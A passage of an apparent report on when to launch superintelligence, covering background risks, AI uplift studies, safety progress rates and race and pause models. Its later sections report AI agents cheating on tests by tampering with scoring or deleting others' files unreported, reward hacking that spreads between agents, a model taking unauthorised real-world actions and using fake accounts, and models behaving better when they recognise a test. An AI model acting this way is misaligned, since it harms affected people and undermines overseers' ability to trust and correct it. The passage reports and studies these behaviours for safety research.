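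| Nuclear war | Verify arms cuts, recognise false alarms, suggest ways out of a crisis | Inspections, fewer weapons, and a rival's access to similar technology |
| Conflict and bad decisions | Predict consequences and find agreements that both sides prefer to fighting | Leaders who take the advice and share power |

Natural disasters are the easiest case. Stopping an asteroid is mainly an engineering problem, and nobody benefits from being hit by one.

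Engineered pandemics are probably the best case for Bostrom's argument, since Ord gives them his highest risk estimate outside AI and much of the solution is technical. But a superintelligence that could design a vaccine within hours would still need factories to make it and people willing to take it. If biotechnology became so easy that almost anyone could cause a catastrophe, preventing one might require the extreme surveillance mentioned earlier. A superintelligence could make that surveillance more effective, but could not make everyone regard it as legitimate.

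The risk of nuclear war is harder for AI to reduce. Better monitoring could reassure governments that their rivals were keeping an agreement, but only if they had already signed one. One state could use superintelligence to disarm the others by force, but a frightened rival might attack before the system was ready, which was also a worry about Reagan's missile shield.

Good advice may also come too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the scientific and political changes of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

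*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore argues that people must solve some problems besides alignment before they have superintelligence to help. New weapons could arrive before an aligned superintelligence does. Some agreements, such as a deal to share power, may be possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

These points weaken the claim that superintelligence would remove almost all other risks, but they don't refute it. A superintelligence that ended the danger from engineered pandemics but did nothing about war would still remove far more of the risk in Ord's table than it left. Someone who thinks great-power war is the main threat has less reason to expect technology to end that threat.

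### Whether existing AI makes biological attacks easier

The protection Bostrom describes would come from a future system, but current AI may be making some of the same dangers worse. The evidence on biological risks is mixed.

The largest public trial of hands-on work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found that AI had little effect. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

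With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. People with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks and tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

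AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The study had only 57 novices, and everyone knew who was using AI. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, so more practiced users might gain more. Most participants (89.6%) said the models' safeguards had caused them little difficulty.

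The two studies may differ because laboratory work requires practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that poor advice from the AI also held novices back in the laboratory trial. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect, which makes the first result less reassuring than it looks.

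The AI company Reflection ran a smaller trial before releasing its Beam model. It asked 20 novices to develop written plans and tested whether Beam helped them more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model materially helped novices, but notes that the results were not statistically significant and that one unusual participant strongly influenced them. Reflection designed the trial to measure the extra risk from releasing Beam, so it is weak evidence about the effect of AI in general.

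*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology could benefit more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. They may therefore be the better group to study. Automation may also reduce the need for practical skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary requests into molecular biology experiments. People still built the laboratory, supplied it and fixed some of its equipment, and the researchers did not test whether it would help a novice do anything dangerous.

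These studies suggest that AI has made biological information much easier to find and understand, but they do not show that it has made a successful attack much more likely. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and the will to carry out the attack.

### Cyberattacks and the defence against them

The evidence of present harm is clearer for cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. As Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), attackers are combining tools originally made for security testing with cheap AI models. These systems search more thoroughly and work faster than human attackers.

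The attacks do not exploit any new kind of weakness. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks are still easy to detect because they make so much noise. But one of its senior technologists expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

Defenders are using the same abilities to find flaws first. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

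However, fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. In October, Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in important software in six months, but its staff had been able to review only about 6,000.

By early November the total had risen to 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed in its public record, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. VulnCheck, a security company, argues that the project is overwhelming the people who maintain the software, many of whom are volunteers. The maintainers of one program, curl, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

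The raw numbers overstate the gap. Many of the findings are unconfirmed, and Anthropic had made only 7,349 of them public. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's analysis against Anthropic's figures and found part of the criticism justified and part based on a misreading. The public record also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix quietly. Even so, a backlog of known flaws is dangerous if attackers can find the same ones with similar AI.

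AI could also write the fixes, but it did poorly in a mid-2026 study. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws. The models rarely blocked every route of attack while leaving the program's behavior unchanged. Some repairs passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause. The sample was small and limited to difficult flaws, and AI companies have since released stronger models.

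A more lasting defence is to prove that a program lacks certain flaws. Tests check only particular inputs, but a proof can cover every input of a given kind, and a computer can check each step. Such proofs used to take experts years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. A proof guarantees only the property it states, so a library proved not to crash could still leak a password. But better AI won't help an attacker get around a correct proof of the right property, though it may find flaws in a program that has only passed tests.

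AI also helps with natural hazards. Meteorologists use it to forecast hurricanes, and earlier warnings can save many lives. But no hurricane could kill everyone, so better forecasts hardly affect the risk of extinction.

### What present harm means for the timing

This harm does not refute the claim that an aligned superintelligence would make people safer, because an AI model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers is neither superintelligent nor doing what its makers intended. Better software proofs also do not show that a superintelligence would be aligned.

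But present AI does make waiting more or less dangerous. Suppose Ord's estimates describe the risk before AI affected it. If AI multiplied the danger from engineered pandemics by 1.4, the pooled estimate from the laboratory trial, the best wait in Binder's model would fall from 40 years to 39. If AI multiplied the danger by 4.2, as it did novices' accuracy in computer-based tests, the best wait would be 32 years, and a tenfold increase would make it 25. These figures are illustrations, because a novice who answers more questions correctly is not proportionally more likely to cause a pandemic. They suggest that AI would have to make the other dangers much worse to justify an early launch on the impersonal view.

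The effect is smaller still if only existing people count, because ordinary deaths already make waiting so harmful. A tenfold increase in the risk from engineered pandemics would raise the yearly hazard in Bostrom's basic model from 2.5% to about 2.8% and shorten the best wait from 9.4 years to 8.5. Bostrom's 2026 model of changing death rates allows for larger increases.

The increase would matter most during a long pause at an intermediate level, when AI could already help attackers but could not yet provide the protection Bostrom expects. The danger during that period would depend on who could use the systems. Under Plan A, expert-level AI would exist for years before superintelligence, but it would be kept in secured data centres. Models that anyone can download are harder to control, and a pause would not remove the copies people already have.

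People could also use time at an intermediate level to make themselves safer by clearing the backlog of software flaws, proving more programs secure, and stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment. The danger might then rise for a few years and fall afterwards. Hurrying would shorten the dangerous period but leave less time to build defences. The most dangerous abilities would still arrive before superintelligence. Measures such as checking DNA orders can also reduce the danger without changing the launch date.

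### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

The most useful biological study would repeat the laboratory trial with current AI models and include people who have some training. It would also have to be much larger, or measure progress in a way that doesn't depend on a few people finishing. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, researchers would need more than a thousand people in each group to detect a 1.4-fold improvement reliably.

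Organisers could repeat the 2022 forecasting tournament with more specific questions. Besides the total risk by 2100, they could ask how likely extinction from causes other than AI takeover would be each year if AI stayed at its present level, and how likely it would be if expert-level systems became widely available. The difference between the two answers would be an estimate of how much a pause at the higher level adds to the background risk. They could also ask separately about catastrophes that people would survive, since experts and superforecasters may disagree mostly about recovery.

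Three figures would measure safety from cyberattacks better than the number of flaws AI finds: how long users remain exposed after someone finds a flaw, how often attackers exploit it in that time, and how much damage they do. Companies could publish these figures for their own products as well as for open-source software. If AI shortened the time to a working fix more than the time to a working attack, that would be good evidence that progress at the present level was already reducing this risk.

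## Whether extra time makes AI safer

A long wait before launching superintelligence is worth its dangers only if the launch becomes safer in the meantime. Forecasters have tried to estimate those dangers, but nobody has measured how quickly the launch is becoming safer, and the timing models depend heavily on that rate.

### What the rate of safety progress stands for

The rate of safety progress is the yearly fall in the probability of catastrophe, and it combines the effects of everything that happens in a year of waiting. Researchers may find better ways to train a model or to see what it is doing, developers may learn to contain it, and governments may write better rules. Conditions can also get worse, for instance if a careless company takes the lead, so the rate could be negative.

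The rate applies to the same kind of system launched at different dates. But developers make their systems more capable while they work on safety, and Gan models the two separately. The monthly hazard is the system's danger multiplied by e<sup>−*S*</sup>, where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. In the main scenario, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The hazard still rises from about 0.5% a month to a level that would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month, because capability grows faster than protection.

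The rates that people have put into their calculations differ enormously.

| Source | Assumption | Fall in risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* | A 50% risk falls by one percentage point a year | 2% at first |
| Open Philanthropy | Twenty years of research halve the risk | 3.4% |
| Bostrom, before AGI | One of several scenarios | 5% |
| Bostrom, first months with AGI | The same scenario | 70% |
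| Gan | Research removes 8.3% of later hazard each month | 64% |

These figures are all estimates. Gan's comes from a guess by the AI Futures Project that outside safety reviews, with a cap on each company's risk, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates the monthly rate from it.

### Why years are a poor unit

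Extra time does not make AI safer by itself. In Gan's model, if safety research achieves nothing, slowing development increases the risk because fairly dangerous systems stay in use for longer. In that case, limits on research that extend the last stage of development from 18 months to 30 raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

The amount of useful work that can be done in a year also varies greatly. Some research has to happen in sequence, because a theory must exist before anyone can build on it, and observing how a system behaves over two years of use takes two years. Other research can't be done until the advanced systems exist. Money and computing power help only up to a point. Gan assumes that a company giving safety research 20 times its usual share of computing power would learn only about 2.7 times as fast.

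AI does a growing share of the work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

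It is unclear how much AI will speed up alignment research. Progress in capability research is easy to measure because better models get higher scores. It is much harder to check whether an alignment method would still work on a superintelligence, so AI may speed up that part of the research less.

Even a small part of safety research that AI cannot speed up makes a large difference to the overall rate of progress. Suppose a set of research projects takes a year at today's pace and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10%. If AI does all of the work ten times as fast, it takes about five weeks, and the probability falls at a rate of 65% a year. If half the work must still go at the old pace, the rate is only about 17% a year, and even infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 19%.

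If AI speeds up all of capability research tenfold, developers would reach in one year the systems that would otherwise have taken ten. Ten years of safety research at the old pace would have lowered a 50% risk to about 17%, but one year of safety research with only half the work sped up would lower it only to 41%.

AI may have begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic counts the acceleration as "dramatic" once AI has made capability progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from an investigation by METR that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September of the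 dangers of faster progress and asked companies to slow down voluntarily.

If Cotra is right, a year of waiting in 2026 isn't comparable with one in 2014, when Bostrom hoped for decades of work on the control problem. A pause that held back capability research while AI kept working on safety could achieve a lot in a short time, but a year's delay that slowed both equally would achieve much less.

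### Before AGI or after it

People who accept that a pause would help still disagree about when to have it. Those who prefer an early pause can point out that a safety method found today may protect every later system, whereas one found just before the last system launches protects only that system. Waiting is also less dangerous while existing systems are weak. Governments need years to pass laws and train inspectors, so a late pause of a few months would be too short. And if alignment needs a new theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, testing a more advanced system will not supply it.

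The argument for a late pause is that researchers learn little from studying systems much weaker than the ones they need to make safe. Researchers who paused in 2020 to study AI safety would have had only models that could barely follow instructions, and could not have seen an agent cheat on a long programming task. This is why Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers have AGI to study.

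Gan compares the two kinds of pause within the 18-month period that begins once AI can do all software engineering. Without a pause, this period ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. The company can pause once, for 12 months, and use its research computing power for safety. The best time to pause depends on whether safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, and on whether knowledge from weaker systems still applies to stronger ones.

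| Productivity of safety research by the end of the period | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | If it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9 | 30% | 27% |

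Waiting is therefore justified only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even then, a well-timed pause lowers the risk by only three points more than an immediate one, while pausing at all lowers it by about 45 points. On these assumptions, whether the pause happens matters more than its exact date.

However, the comparison does not show whether stopping today would be better than waiting for that period to begin. Answering that requires knowing how much of today's safety research will still apply in a few years, and the best evidence so far comes from model tests.

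### What tests of current models show

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each of 20 models 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train their models on them. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using, without reporting it.

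| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences in the table must come from how the companies train their models, what they spend on the problem, and the size and purpose of each model, rather than from progress over time. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon are dated only six days apart, yet one model cheated more than twice as often as the other. OpenAI also did not have more years to work on the problem than its competitors.

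The table does show that existing methods can achieve much lower rates. A developer with a high rate might therefore gain more from copying a competitor than from an extra year of its own research. That favours a pause in which companies share what they know, as they would under Plan A, over one in which each keeps its methods secret.

A low cheating rate does not by itself mean a low probability of catastrophe, because harm also depends on what a model can do when it cheats. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has warned that the consequences could grow even if the rate stayed the same, because more capable models may find cheats that do more damage and are harder to detect, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The cheating rate and the probability of catastrophe may still be connected, since Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat in training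 went on to worse misconduct, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

Tests of single agents can also miss what happens in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. 94% cheated when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had passed, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. Of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record to copy from, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Companies increasingly use agents in teams, so Gray Swan's figures may make the same models look better behaved than they are at work.

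#### Models that recognise a test

A second set of results compares models from one developer, which should be better evidence about the effect of extra time. In nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). UK AISI, which had run the test, then recreated the situation in simulations. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 did and said more often that they were in a test.

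The two remaining possible explanations are that Anthropic trained the newer models better, or that the models behave well because they detect that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which is correct.

The second explanation could account for a large improvement. Suppose a model attacks in 30% of the runs it believes are real and never attacks when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, it attacks in 24% of all runs. An otherwise identical successor that suspects a test in 80% of runs would attack in only 6%, although it is just as dangerous outside the laboratory.

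Recognising a test can also have the opposite effect. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated, and attacked them. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. What a model writes about being in a test is therefore poor evidence of why it acts, and researchers cannot simply subtract the effect of recognising a test from the results.

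Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says that the situation is simulated. A model that attacks in a test has shown that it will attack under some conditions. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised the test shows very little about what it would do otherwise, so real improvement is hard to demonstrate.

Even taken at face value, test results don't always improve with newer models. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two of its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The two tests measure different things, so this is not necessarily a recovery, but it shows how much the apparent trend depends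 on the choice of test and models.

Testers may also be losing some of their ability to see what models do. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If monitors miss more cheating each year, the recorded rate of cheating can fall even if the true rate does not.

The tests show that developers can greatly reduce some kinds of misconduct, but not yet that the danger of a launch falls with time, let alone how quickly.

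### What a regulator can promise without knowing the rate

Governments may have to set rules before anyone has better evidence. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines two promises governments might make. A risk ceiling limits the hazard in any month. For example, the AI Futures Project has suggested allowing each company at most a 1% existential risk per month. A development deadline limits how many months any level of capability may be delayed, so that the leading developer keeps its lead.

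Both promises depend on how much hazard a month of safety research removes, which Gan calls its productivity. The regulator does not know the productivity when it writes the rules. Gan requires it to name the lowest productivity it cannot rule out, rather than rely on a best guess. A rule guarantees the two promises only if both hold at that productivity and at every higher one.

The ceiling requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge, and acquiring that knowledge takes time. Let *h* be the monthly hazard of the final system if people had no safety knowledge at all, *c* the ceiling, and *k* the most knowledge that researchers can add in a month. Development must then last at least

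*T* = ln(*h*/*c*)/*k*

months. Knowledge is on the same scale as *S* above, so adding about 0.69 halves the hazard. In Gan's scenario, *h* is about 57 times *c*, and researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. With all of a company's computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 months of development at full speed plus a lead of 12. But if safety research is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, the minimum is more than 34 months. No rule can then keep both promises, however cleverly the regulator arranges the pauses.

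A pause has to meet three conditions to keep both promises:

- It must start before the hazard breaks the ceiling. Research cannot undo a danger that people have already run, and the system they keep using during the pause must also stay below the ceiling.
- It must last long enough to protect the development that follows, including the most dangerous system at the end.
- It must end within the lead, because a longer pause would let a rival overtake the developer.

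These conditions can leave only a short period in which to start a pause. In the last row of the earlier table, later research is more productive and half of early knowledge stops applying. With a ceiling about three times as high as in the main scenario, a 12-month pause works in this case only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before then, research is too unproductive and too much of what it yields will be out of date by the end, while a later pause starts after the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling. At the main scenario's ceiling, no starting date works, since even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months.

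Development could still be dangerous if the companies kept their promises. The scenario's ceiling on the combined hazard from three companies is about 4.9% a month, and a hazard that stayed at that level for 30 months would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe. The policies Gan simulates are much safer because they keep the hazard well below the ceiling most of the time. A larger problem is that outside assessors would have to judge whether a company was under the ceiling, but nobody can observe the monthly hazard of losing control of AI. Gan's model idealises that step.

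The paper gives a reason to measure productivity before relying on it. A regulator that can rule out only productivity below 69% of the assumed level can keep both promises, but its policy makes customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If it can rule out any productivity below the assumed level, the loss falls to 4.1%.

### Measurements that would show whether waiting works

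This year's models differ from last year's in both safety methods and capability, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either. Researchers could separate the two by retraining an older model with each year's new safety methods. If its misconduct kept falling, the methods would be improving, since the model's underlying capability would have stayed about the same. Researchers could also apply an old method, unchanged, to each new generation of models. If the method lost half its effect with every generation, early research would be worth much less than its advocates hope, and the case for a late pause would be stronger.

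The tests would have to stay the same from one generation to the next. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes cheating easier to count by building detectable cheats into ordinary computing tasks. A program can then record whether an agent used one, without a person or another AI judging each run. Such a test would also need scenarios that developers had never seen, and some in which several agents work together.

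Researchers could check whether models behave differently when they recognise a test by varying how realistic the same scenario looks. They could also compare test results with the number of serious incidents per million hours of ordinary use, which companies would have to disclose. If misconduct in tests fell but incidents in ordinary use did not, the models would probably have become better at recognising tests. If both fell over several model generations at most developers, that would be good evidence that the models' behaviour had improved.

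One year is too short to detect safety improving at the rates the timing models assume. If a model cheats in 4.1% of runs and safety improves by 10% a year, its successor a year later will cheat in about 3.7%. Researchers would need roughly 35,000 independent runs of each model to detect that difference reliably. After five years the rate would be 2.4%, and about 1,800 runs of each model would be enough. The rapid progress Bostrom expects just after AGI arrives would be much easier to detect.

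Capabilities are changing quickly enough to make even this difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds that they are becoming harder to measure. Before testing each new model, researchers could partly allow for this by publishing a prediction of how it will behave. Repeatedly correct predictions would give some reason to trust their forecast for a system that nobody can safely test by trial and error. If each generation surprised them, a falling rate of misconduct would be much less reassuring.

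## Competition, leads and agreements

Even if waiting makes AI safer, a developer that waits alone may let a less careful rival launch first. Whether waiting lowers the total risk depends on the size of the developer's lead, how its rivals respond, and how well the developers can check on one another.

### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race between *n* teams. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

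A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care which team succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two developers, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither developer knows how capable it or its rival is. If both take every precaution, each has a 50% chance of winning with a safe AI, so its expected value is 0.5. But each can gain by being slightly less careful than the other. If both are at a safety level of 0.8, each has an expected value of 0.4. Either developer can then cut its safety to 0.7 and, if the other stays at 0.8, raise its chance of winning from 50% to 59.5% and its expected value to about 0.42, even though its AI becomes more dangerous.

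Each developer keeps cutting safety until a further cut would no longer benefit it. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises the chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the developer would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain, ε*se*/µ, equals the loss, ε/2, when *s* = µ/(2*e*), which here is 0.5. At that level of safety, the race ends in disaster half the time, and each developer can expect 0.25, half of what each would get if both took every precaution.

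The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, all with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. It falls as µ rises, because precautions then reduce a team's chance of winning by less. Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. If they know all of them, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so with *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

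This apparent argument against transparency depends on the teams choosing their safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. They find that hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Their result is more relevant to an agreement, which depends on each side reacting to what the other does.

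*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Those who fell behind took more risks. A game is weak evidence about companies, but the finding suggests that a slowdown could backfire if it left one competitor trailing.

### What companies can achieve without a common rule

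In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at a fixed rate, and a firm whose AI gets ahead of safety risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the danger is small, the firms race. If it is moderate, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is large, unrestrained racing no longer makes sense, and a leader will wait for safety or its rival to catch up. Companies might therefore slow down without any law, but only if they recognise that the danger is large.

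Gan (2026) is more pessimistic in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A company that speeds up keeps the commercial benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it adds. The takeoff begins once AI can do all software engineering. In the main scenario, three companies race through it in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they use for research would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the risk to about 4%. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

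Most of the pressure in this model comes from competition for commercial leadership. Removing that competition closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit, or 69% if the starting risk is 25%. These percentages depend on Gan's assumption that racing companies spend half their computing power on research.

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so each company gains as much as before from hurrying. The accord could still lower the risk by getting companies to do more safety work. In the model, requiring every company to use a quarter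 of its computing power for safety reduces the risk from 75% to 54%.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes going further in three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Anthropic has promised to do this whatever its competitors do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a legal speed limit on self-improving AI among the principles Amodei added in November.

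### A pause by one country or by two

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same kind of model to two countries. The follower starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for the spread of methods from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

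*T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

months, where *G* is the gap in capability, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. This version of the formula keeps the follower's research speed constant. In the full model research accelerates, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month, and it accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. That is the longest the leader can pause alone without losing its lead.

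The table gives the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe, for a takeoff that would last 18 or 36 months at full speed.

| Policy | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader pauses alone, for at most about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

With an 18-month takeoff, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% risk, barely lower than if the leader paused alone. An agreement therefore helps mainly because it allows a longer pause.

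How the leader uses the time matters more. The 29% figure is for a leader that moves its research computing power into safety work. If it used that computing power to serve customers instead, the risk would be 71% and the follower would overtake it.

In this model, some ways of slowing down when others don't increase the total risk. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk lowers the risk from its own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the total from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader mostly late in development, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower then reaches the same stage with fewer precautions. Whether slowing down alone helps therefore depends on when the leader slows and what it does in the meantime.

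#### The assumptions behind the figures

All these percentages follow from assumptions and do not measure real danger. The most important assumption is that the danger ends for both countries once either completes the takeoff. Gan suggests that the winner might use its AI to defend against the other country's AI. This is close to Bostrom's 2003 claim that a successful superintelligence would protect people from other threats, but Gan's suggestion concerns AI that merely surpasses top experts.

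If the follower's development instead stays dangerous until the follower also finishes, the risk is 99% when both race, 94% when the leader pauses alone and 79% after a 24-month mutual pause. If the follower's safety work were as productive as the leader's, instead of half as productive, the risk when the leader pauses alone would fall from 94% to 62%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that racing encourages secrecy, which makes safety work harder to share.

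The starting risk and the productivity of safety research come from the AI Futures Project's guesses. The length of the takeoff also matters, as the table shows. After a 36-month mutual pause with the slower takeoff, 8.9 of the 10.3 percentage points of risk come from the follower. If both countries did equal safety research during the pause, the total risk would be 1.5%. The figures for mutual pauses assume that neither country cheats.

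#### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

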